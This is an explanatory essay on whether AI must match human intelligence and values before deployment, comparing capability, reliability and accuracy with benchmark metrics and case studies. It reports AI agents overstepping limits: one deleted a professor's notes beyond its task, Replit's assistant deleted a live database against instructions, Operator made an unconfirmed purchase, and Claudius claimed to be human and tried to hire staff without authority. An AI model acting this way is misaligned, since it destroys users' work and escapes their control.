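# Capability and Reliability: Must AI Match Human Intelligence Before It Is Safe to Deploy?

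## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer customers and run small businesses, but they make mistakes that a competent person in the same job would not. People who work on AI safety and governance disagree about what follows from this. One common argument holds that a system should not be deployed until it matches human intelligence and understands human values. A common reply is that what a system can do is separate from how reliably it does it, and that the safety of a given use depends mostly on reliability.

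A shop in an office lunchroom shows how widely capability and reliability can differ. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, with the start-up Andon Labs, put a version of its model Claude in charge of selling snacks and merchandise to Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. The model, which staff called Claudius, worked as an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools such as websites and databases to take actions over many steps. At first it lost money, sold tungsten cubes well below cost and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop recovered after the company gave Claudius newer models, better tools and fixed procedures. Claudius found suppliers, set profitable prices and completed sales. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business spread to New York and London.

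The staff still had to supervise Claudius. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and its manager, a second agent, were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anybody. Anthropic concluded that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support". Many customers were trying to trick Claudius for fun, so the shop was a harsher test than an ordinary lunchroom, and newer models have since come out. But it is common for an agent to be able to do a job on most days and still need someone to watch it.

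### The argument in four steps

An observer of the onion affair might draw a general conclusion from it. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Current AI systems fall short of human-level behavioural intelligence.
2. They also lack a full grasp of human values.
3. A system is ready for deployment only if it has both.
4. So current AI systems are not ready for deployment.

Human-level behavioural intelligence means acting as well as a competent person across the situations that a person handles. Only conduct counts, so it doesn't matter whether the system is conscious or works inside anything like a brain. The standard is still broad, because those situations include unusual ones. For example, a human running a shop from a small fridge might well have asked somebody before signing an onion futures contract, even without having heard of the law against onion futures.

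Step 2 is about what a system aims at. A system could be very good at getting results and still pursue the wrong ones, or give one person's wishes too much weight against everyone else's. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its bad decisions because its training had pushed it towards being helpful, which led it to do business like a friend who wants above all to be nice. Such an agent can give away its profit margin even when it has calculated the margin correctly.

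Both of these steps describe AI systems, while step 3 sets a standard for using them. Without that standard, the argument shows only that AI systems are imperfect, and nothing follows about whether anyone should use them. Since the standard requires a system to meet both requirements, either descriptive step is enough to show that it fails. A defender of deployment therefore gains little by showing that AI has nearly reached human intelligence if it still misjudges what people value. If the defender already grants that AI makes mistakes but denies that it must be free of them before it is deployed, more examples of mistakes do little to help the critic.

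### Three meanings of "not deployable"

Deployment is putting a system to real use at a stated level of access, autonomy and human review. Access is what the system can reach. Claudius could browse the web and see its stock, but Anthropic withheld a payment interface. Autonomy is what the system may decide by itself, and Claudius could set prices. Human review is a person checking an output before it takes effect. Claudius had to go through a person for every purchase because it had no way to pay.

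In 2026, Andon Labs deployed another Claude-based agent, Luna, with very different powers from Claudius's. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop in San Francisco, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company's founders helped with the lease and the permits. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna made nearly all the other decisions about planning and stocking the shop and hired its two human employees, but scheduled nobody for opening day and got one of them to come in only at the last minute. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that by August Luna had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that it needed a reminder of the attendance policy it had written.

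So the conclusion in step 4 is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody should use current AI systems at all. That would have closed both shops, and it would also rule out a chatbot that drafts a letter for its user to correct.

The argument may mean that nobody should use AI agents for work that calls for judgment. Judgment is deciding well when there is no quick, checkable answer, and it includes working out what another person wanted. On this reading, an agent may look up a supplier's price but should not decide whether a customer deserves a refund or an employee deserves to be fired.

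Or it may mean that nobody should use them without human review. This would allow assistance, even with work that needs judgment, because a person checks the output before it takes effect, but would forbid automation, where the output takes effect unchecked. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan draw nearly the same line in *New Paper*, though they call assistance "augmentation". They write that a coding assistant that sometimes suggests a wrong variable name is an annoyance, while an autonomous agent that runs an industrial plant with highly variable results is unacceptable.

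A ban on judgment work can allow a task that a ban on unreviewed work would forbid. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* describes how William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked a Claude agent to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. The task needed little judgment, because a page number is either right or wrong. The agent found a citation to page 485 that should have been to page 484, but it also deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, which he later recovered from Dropbox. A ban on judgment work would have allowed this task, while a review requirement would have prevented the deletion if the review had covered the agent's actions as well as its list of corrections.

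Each reading needs its own version of step 3. The claim that any use of AI requires human-level intelligence and values is much stronger than the claim that unreviewed use requires them. Two people can disagree about whether AI is "deployable" and still agree on every actual case, because one takes "not deployable" to mean that AI should be banned and the other takes it to mean that AI needs supervision.

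### Capability, reliability and accuracy

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, under favourable conditions, so one good run is enough to show it. In this sense, Claudius was capable of running a small shop, and Baude's agent was capable of checking citations.

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it can do. A reliable system does the task the same way each time. It copes with ordinary variation, such as a reworded request or a website that fails to load. It gives warning when it is likely to fail, and when it does fail, the damage is limited. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts these four parts to AI agents from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Its definition leaves out deliberate attacks and whether a system has good values, so a system could be reliable and still violate step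 2.

Accuracy is the average share of tasks that a system completes correctly. Most tests of AI report it, and it is easy to mistake for either of the other two. It can miss damage altogether. For example, a test that checked only the page references would have given Baude's agent credit for the one it caught. Careful tests inspect everything the agent changed, but they still produce an average, which does not show how the failures are distributed.

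### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 90% and always fails the rest, while the erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing any task. Their accuracy is the same, but anyone who worked with them could tell them apart, because only the steady agent's failures are predictable.

Two measures separate capability from reliability. The older one, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k tries at a task. It comes from tests of computer programming, where a programmer can run several attempts through automatic checks and keep one that works. For work like customer service, where every attempt reaches a customer, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k tries succeed. With a single try, both measures equal the accuracy.

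Over eight tries, the steady agent scores 90% on both measures because repeating a task doesn't change its result. If the erratic agent's tries are independent, its chance of succeeding on all eight is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. Its chance of failing all eight is 0.1 to the eighth power, or one in a hundred million.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
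| pass@8 | 90% | above 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

These agents are the two extremes. With independent tries, any agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%, and it is higher the more the agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

Neither agent is better in every situation. An employer who knows which task the steady agent fails can give that task to a person and the rest to the agent, but no number of retries will get the agent to do that task. The erratic agent can do every task, and with a good check on its output and a few retries it will almost always succeed. Without that check, or when a first mistake cannot be undone, it is not safe to use for any task. This is one reason human review matters so much when deciding whether to deploy an AI.

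In practice a tester runs each task a fixed number of times, n, and counts the successes, c. Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures by looking at every possible group of k runs among the n:

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent tries a task four times and succeeds three times, its runs form six pairs. Both runs succeeded in three of the pairs, so pass^2 for this task is one half. Every pair has at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

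Real agents fall at different points between the extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent left the records in the right state and changed nothing else. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and completed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. If its failures had been spread evenly across the tasks, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times, so Opus 5 is much closer to the steady agent. On the tasks it did not complete every time, its success rate works out at about 36%.

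Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, looks more like the erratic agent. It averaged 51.70%, solving 89.35% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) but only 10.93% every time (pass^20). It solved nearly four in five tasks on some attempts but not others, so pass@20 alone would greatly overstate how much of the work it can be trusted to do. The customers in these tests were simulated and cooperative, so the results are weak evidence of how either model would cope with customers like Claudius's.

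Published work does not always use these terms in the same way. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by average success rate, whereas "at least some of the time" suggests something closer to pass@k. Consistency is not good in itself, because an agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent. On one class of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. Pass^k also covers only the first part of reliability, repetition under the same conditions. It does not measure whether an agent gives a warning or how much harm a failure does.

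### Four positions

Four positions on the argument recur. They differ over step 3 and over what will happen to the gap between capability and reliability. Those who think AI is too far from human accept the argument and would keep current systems out of use, in one or another of the three senses, until they have human-level intelligence and understand human values. Those who think reliability lags, including Rabanser and colleagues, say it has improved more slowly than capability and will hold deployment back unless developers work on it directly. Those who think reliability will catch up expect further gains in capability to improve it. Those who would deploy within limits reject step 3 and ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

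## The case that AI falls too far short of human intelligence and values to be deployed

Those who think AI falls too far short of humans worry mostly about situations that nobody planned for. An employer's rules and a developer's pre-release tests cover the cases that somebody foresaw. People handle the rest with common sense and a feeling for what matters. If an AI system has neither, the argument goes, it will do well until it meets a case outside the rules and tests, and will then fail where nobody has prepared for a failure. Adding rules and tests would cover more cases but still leave some that nobody foresaw. This is the reasoning behind step 3, which requires the system itself to have the common sense and feeling for what matters that people have.

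Holders of this view disagree about what exactly is missing, and the disagreement affects which uses they would forbid.

### Commitment and common sense

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith argued that AI lacks the commitment that judgment requires. He distinguished judgment from reckoning, which is calculation in a broad sense, from arithmetic to picking out a face in a photograph. Smith thought computers were already extraordinarily good at reckoning. Judgment, as he used the word, is careful thought that fits the actual situation and rests on an ethical commitment to getting it right. A person with judgment gives up a mental picture that no longer matches the world. For example, a clerk whose records list a customer as dead will distrust the records when the customer walks in. In his view, a reckoning system has only the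 records to go on, because nothing in the world matters to it.

Smith's main practical fear was that people would rely on reckoning systems for work that needs judgment. That supports banning machines from judgment work, but it still allows them to do reckoning, even when nobody reviews the result. His standard is also higher than human-level behavioural intelligence, which is assessed only by conduct. A system that always acted as if it cared would meet the behavioural standard and still fail Smith's. Its lack of commitment would matter for safety only if it eventually affected what the system did.

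Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, argued in *Rebooting AI* (2019) that nobody should trust systems that learn statistical patterns without a basic grasp of time, space, cause and effect, and other people. Such common sense lets an agent foresee the effects of an action it has never taken and fill in what an instruction leaves unsaid. William Baude presumably saw no need to tell his agent to leave the rest of his notes alone, since any human assistant would have known to do so.

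Marcus and Davis took their examples of failure from the systems of the 2010s, and those examples are now dated. They wanted developers to build in knowledge and reasoning and to adopt good engineering practices, such as backup systems and safety margins, so they were not against AI as such. Their case supports human review wherever a mistake would be serious, until systems have common sense. Marcus's more recent criticism is about dependability. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) called Anthropic's coding agent a real advance but objected to a popular graph from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, because it shows the length of task that agents complete only half the time. Someone could accept that objection and still think that AI has plenty of common sense.

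### Why passing one test says little about the next

A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and then licenses that person to drive for decades. This works because human skills are linked. Someone who stops for a red light in the rain will almost certainly stop for one at dusk.

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that when a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and most agents, solves one problem, we can't infer that it will solve others that look much the same to a person. A model may answer a question correctly in one wording and get it wrong in another, or summarise a real book well and then summarise, just as confidently, a book that does not exist. She quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse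 than people".

One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such remarks. Newer models have long since replaced those, so the result is evidence that models can fail in this way, but not of how current models would perform.

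An older case shows how a test can conceal the problem. In 2018 researchers reported on a neural network that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant with high accuracy. It relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions. Testing it on more photographs from the same collection would not have revealed the fault, because the rulers would have followed the same pattern. Exams written for people can mislead for a similar reason. Bar examiners assume that a candidate has not memorised a large part of the internet, so a pass is weaker evidence of how a model would treat a client than of how a person would.

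Mitchell wants to find out what people can trust these systems to do and how closely to supervise them. That aim supports human review and limits that vary with the use, but she does not conclude that people should stop using the systems.

An AI system can be better than a person on average and still be more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99,000 of 100,000 jobs are of kinds that somebody foresaw and tested, and the other 1,000 are not.

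| | Failures in 99,000 foreseen jobs | Failures in 1,000 unforeseen jobs | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 99 (0.1%) | 300 (30%) | 399 |
| Person | 990 (1%) | 50 (5%) | 1,040 |

The AI system fails less than half as often as the person, and on a test of only foreseen jobs it would fail a tenth as often. But three quarters of its failures happen on unforeseen jobs, which nobody tested. Suppose each unforeseen failure does c times as much harm as a foreseen one. The AI and the person then do equal harm when 99 + 300c = 990 + 50c, or when c is about 3.6. If c is higher, the person is safer. A c that high is plausible, because people put safeguards around the failures they expect. Losing a year of notes could have been a disaster for Baude, far worse than the nuisance of a wrong page number.

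### Knowledge that nobody can write down

Peter Denning, a computer scientist, thinks that no amount of development will close the gap between AI and human intelligence. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, Taylor & Francis' announcement of his book *Turing's Mistake*, presents his argument that much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can use it but cannot put it into words. Denning includes common sense, everyday dealings with other people, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. A violinist, for example, can play beautifully without being able to tell a pupil how. Computers can process only what somebody has encoded in physical form, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode. As evidence, he cites Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to compile common sense as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries but still had not captured common sense.

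Denning concludes that if machines can't pick up the context people leave unsaid, it may be impossible to make them follow human intentions reliably. He expects networks of AI agents to do severe harm without ever reaching human intelligence, and he considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

Cyc is weaker evidence against today's AI than it seems. Its builders tried to write common sense down, and their failure suggests that this can't be done. Neural networks don't need common sense in written form, because they learn from examples, somewhat as the violinist's pupil learns by listening. Denning himself expects them to develop tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot read. This is a good reason to think machines will misread people in ways that are hard to predict, but it doesn't show that their conduct must always fall short. If the standard counts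 only conduct, the lack of feelings like the violinist's matters only if it changes what a machine does.

If he is right, AI will never be ready to deploy. But he recommends pulling back from automation and refusing to be subservient to machines, which is closer to banning unreviewed use than to banning chatbots.

### The objection from values

Some people would still object to deployment if AI had better judgment. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, base their case mainly on step 2, the claim that AI lacks a full grasp of human values. They use a three-level scale of autonomy. A level 1 system achieves objectives that somebody has set, a level 2 system also adapts to changes around it, and a level 3 system develops its own objectives. They call AI "fully autonomous" if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight.

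Adewumi and colleagues make twelve arguments, the first being that a system able to replace its goal might adopt one that threatens humanity. Seven more concern bad values. For example, models that learn from human data may pick up human prejudice and deceit along with human skills, and the deceit may surface only after deployment. Adewumi and colleagues refuse to put a time limit on their position because some of their arguments would hold however good AI became. Several of these grow stronger as AI improves, since a capable system with bad aims can do more damage than a clumsy one.

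They oppose only full autonomy, not all autonomous AI, so their conclusion is narrower than the title of their paper may suggest. Claudius pursued a goal that Anthropic had given it, so it would fall outside their definition of full autonomy even when nobody checked its prices. But they also say that autonomous weapons at level 2, without responsible oversight, are enough to pose an existential threat. This suggests that what a system can do to people matters at least as much as where its objectives come from. Of the three meanings of "not deployable", their position best fits a ban on use without human review, at least where the stakes are high.

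None of these writers calls for an end to every use of AI. Even among the people most doubtful about AI, there is little support for the view that it should not be deployed at all.

### Whether human-level intelligence has already arrived

All of this assumes that the shortfall exists. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that it does. They think a system qualifies if it has enough breadth and depth of ability, with people as the standard for what is enough. Breadth means competence in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in those areas. They don't require a machine to be free of error or good at everything, because no human is, or to think as humans do, because an alien could be intelligent without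 doing so.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, reaches the opposite verdict on slightly older models. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores models on ten equally weighted abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, speed, and storing new long-term memories. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored a little under 60% overall and zero on storing memories.

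Much of this dispute is about how much a single missing ability should matter. Under Hendrycks's weights, a system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing on the tenth scores 90% and is not AGI. Chen and his co-authors could call the same system intelligent, much as people call someone with severe amnesia intelligent. The GPT-5 score is out of date because stronger models have followed, but the criteria still differ.

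The list of abilities is more useful than either verdict for deciding whether to deploy a system. Poor memory hardly matters in an agent that checks one citation at a time, but it is a serious fault in a shop manager, as Luna showed when it needed a reminder of its own attendance policy. Neither criterion measures values, so accepting the *Nature* comment would not refute step 2.

### Where the gaps are in 2026

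AI abilities are still uneven, even within one trade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents, working on their own, succeeded at 79% of real research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. They succeeded at only 35% of tasks that involved launching such runs, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. Some of these tasks may be harder for people too, so this unevenness isn't necessarily unhumanlike. Still, a manager should not infer from an agent's record on one task that it can do the next. The agents are also improving. From March to October, their estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled, from 23% to 46%.

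AI agents do best when their results are easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers that spring, found that on such work agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. For example, they can recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. The report found them significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

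The way developers train models is a likely explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but hard when success is vague or takes months to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Most benchmarks also use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) similarly criticizes the mechanical scoring of success and failure. A lack of judgment would therefore show most in the work that is hardest to train for and to score.

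METR tried to measure some of that work in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tasks that called for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared them with humans. METR (2026) had already included a set of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

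The models fell short of the humans at scoring arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements could both be true if the bar marks competent work and "useful" means something METR would want to run, but the article defines neither term. The claim that no design was useful is therefore poor evidence that models can't do this work at all.

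METR's researchers also apply a demanding standard. Most competent people could not design an evaluation that specialists would find useful, so a failure here is stronger evidence that AI falls short of experts than that it falls short of people in general. Scoring arguments is closer to a test of human-level judgment, though much depends on who the humans were, and Newsroom America gives no scores to show how large the gap was. The task is also fairly different from the judgment that most jobs need. A model might rate arguments about free will badly and still decide correctly when a customer deserves a refund, or the reverse. Matt Putz, a contributor to METR's update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

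### From a general shortfall to an unsafe use

Even if AI judgment is worse than human judgment and stays so for years, critics of deployment would still have to show that this makes a particular use unsafe.

Many of AI's shortfalls don't matter for a given job. An agent that designs poor evaluations may still be good at finding a supplier for tungsten cubes. Some shortfalls even make a system safer. METR found agents weak at stealth, and an employer wouldn't want them to match people at hiding what they do.

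Matching human intelligence and values would not be enough to make a use of AI safe. Hospitals supervise junior doctors even though they have human intelligence and values. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) complain that people often define human intelligence as whatever most humans have, and that humans have failed for generations to solve many ethical, social and political problems. They would rather have AI that complements people, which must, among other things, be smart enough to know when it cannot solve a problem alone and to ask for help.

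Defenders of the human standard can reasonably reply that an agent must notice something is odd before it can ask for help, and that noticing such things is a large part of common sense. Claudius, for example, was ready to go ahead with the onion contract. If an agent needs human-level intelligence to recognise when it lacks that intelligence, then the requirement that it ask for help is no easier to meet than step 3.

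Other safeguards can protect against strange cases when an agent's own judgment fails. Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay, and that limit applied to every purchase whether or not Claudius noticed anything odd about it. Driverless cars carry passengers on public roads without understanding most of life as a human does. In the invented example above, the person was safer only if an unforeseen failure did more than about 3.6 times as much damage as an ordinary one, and a spending limit or a backup copy can reduce that damage without making the system more intelligent. To condemn a particular use, a critic needs to know how often strange cases come up in it, how badly the system handles them and whether anything would stop the damage. That case may be hard to make against an agent that edits backed-up documents, and easy to make against one that runs an industrial plant.

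## The case that capability has grown faster than reliability

An agent can also fail at work that somebody foresaw and tested, and that it has already done correctly. People who think reliability lags behind capability worry about this more than about unusual cases. They grant that today's agents can do much of the available work, but say nobody can count on an agent to do the same work correctly the next time.

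Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton make the fullest version of this case. They begin with agents that had passed their makers' own assessments and then failed in use. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An average success rate does not show the risk of such failures, because it counts a deleted database and a misnamed folder as one failure each.

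### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these four parts with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory (mix) | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
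| | Trajectory (order) | Whether the runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resource | How little the cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data and tools change format but not meaning, as a share of normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the user words the request differently, as a share of normal accuracy |
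| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close the stated confidence comes to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the consequences are when the agent does break a rule |

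Some of these matter more in some jobs than in others. An auditor who has to check how an agent reached its decisions will care whether it follows the same steps each time. A manager with a budget will care about resource consistency, since an agent might call its tools three times for a request one day and 47 times for the same request the next.

Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination is how well its confidence separates the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check. An agent whose confidence is always 20 points too high is poorly calibrated, but if it still ranks its tasks correctly, a manager could let it handle the half it is surest of and give the rest to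 a person. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. It averages the squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) over all the tasks and, in this version, subtracts that average from 1, so a higher score is better.

The formula for outcome consistency is:

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task that succeeds in 90% of runs scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, the lowest possible score, because nobody could predict whether the next run will succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The steady agent from the earlier example therefore scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64, although both complete 90% of their tasks.

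A bad agent can still score well for consistency. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, completed only 20.5% of a set of airline tasks but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. It was consistent mostly because it kept failing.

### Why safety has a separate score

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. It doesn't include safety, which Rabanser and colleagues score separately. They multiply the chance that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtract the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule 64% of the time with an average severity of 0.7, so its safety score was 1 − 0.64 × 0.7, or about 0.55.

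The team left safety out of the average because the worst violations are rare. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would score 0.99 for safety, and including that score would raise its average. The team treats any fall in safety as a separate warning that no gain elsewhere can offset.

The separate score doesn't quite solve the problem, because it is itself an average. One severe violation in 100 tasks gives a score of 0.99, and so do four trivial ones. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent would have to look at the individual violations.

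### How the team tested 15 models

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Each question has one short correct answer, and people usually get more than 90% of them right. In the other benchmark, the airline part of τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated passenger and changes bookings under the airline's rules. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

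Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. It also tried five rewordings of each task, which another model wrote in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. The team made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2 and changed formats, so that a departure at 14:00:00 might become 2:00 PM. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious the violations were.

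Language models normally choose their words partly at random. The team turned this randomness off in the models that allowed it, so any remaining variation in those models came from other sources, such as small differences in the way busy servers do arithmetic. Many products leave the randomness on, so their users may see less consistency than the team measured.

### Where reliability improved and where it did not

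Over two years of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists one agent with 25.7% accuracy and an overall reliability score of 0.82, and another with 79.2% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.84.

The newest models follow the same pattern. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team publishes its scores, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists reliability scores of 0.89 on the airline tasks and 0.79 on GAIA. Most of the difference was in consistency, where the model scored 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

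Most models were weak on consistency. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Their costs also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA.

The agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, though the test of broken tools was mild. A failed call could be retried up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about one fault in ten would outlast all three retries, and about 2% of calls would fail for good. A real outage can be much worse. Rewording the tasks reduced accuracy more. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks when the passenger used different words, but several lost a lot on GAIA, including one that lost nearly a third.

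Calibration clearly improved, most of all in Anthropic's models. Early models often expressed high confidence when they were wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7 was if anything underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA scored 0.57 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5, so its confidence gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong. Perhaps the mistakes that remain in a very accurate agent are the hardest to notice, but users still need to be warned about them.

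Wrong answers can be expensive when they come without a warning. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The airline's policy ruled this out, but the answer gave no sign of doubt that might have led him to check. When the airline refused to pay, he took it to a Canadian tribunal, which ordered it to pay damages.

Recent models also broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, and severe violations were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

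### How far reliability lags

The headline finding compares accuracy with a reliability score on quite a different scale. Even the least accurate of the 15 agents, which completed 16.7% of its tasks across the two benchmarks, scored 0.69 for reliability on the tracker. The most accurate completed 80.0% and scored 0.85. Between these two agents, accuracy rose by about three quarters of the distance to a perfect score, and reliability by about half. Reliability still lags, but less dramatically than a chart with a steep line for accuracy and an almost flat one for reliability suggests.

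Robustness flattens the line further because it makes up a third of the overall score, and nearly every agent was already close to the top on two of its three metrics. The team chose to weight the three dimensions equally, and a reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new research, complained that the team gave deployers no guidance on choosing other weights. The reviewer also suspected that some of the metrics rise and fall together. However, the team chose its metrics before running the experiments, so it is less likely to have picked them to produce a lag.

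Accuracy and reliability are also more closely related than the word "gap" suggests. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, the correlation between them is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Part of the reason is that the metrics still depend partly on accuracy, although the team designed them to be independent of it. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would score 0.32 for predictability at 16.7% accuracy and 0.83 at 80.0%, without knowing any more about its own limits. The real agents with those accuracies scored 0.43 and 0.81.

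Much of the apparent progress in predictability could therefore come from agents' accuracy rising toward the high confidence they already reported, but not all of it can. One agent answered 68.5% of the GAIA questions correctly and scored 0.97 for calibration. It would have scored under 0.8 if it had claimed 90% confidence every time.

These figures support a narrower claim than the headline. More accurate agents are usually more reliable, but reliability has improved less than accuracy, and on open-ended tasks like those in GAIA it has hardly improved in the newest models.

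### A mistake in the preprint

Many people know the study from its preprint, which calculated outcome consistency wrongly. The calculation was meant to compare how much an agent's results varied with the most they could have varied. But the formula estimated the variation in a way that suits a small sample from a larger population, which made the estimate too large for pass-or-fail results.

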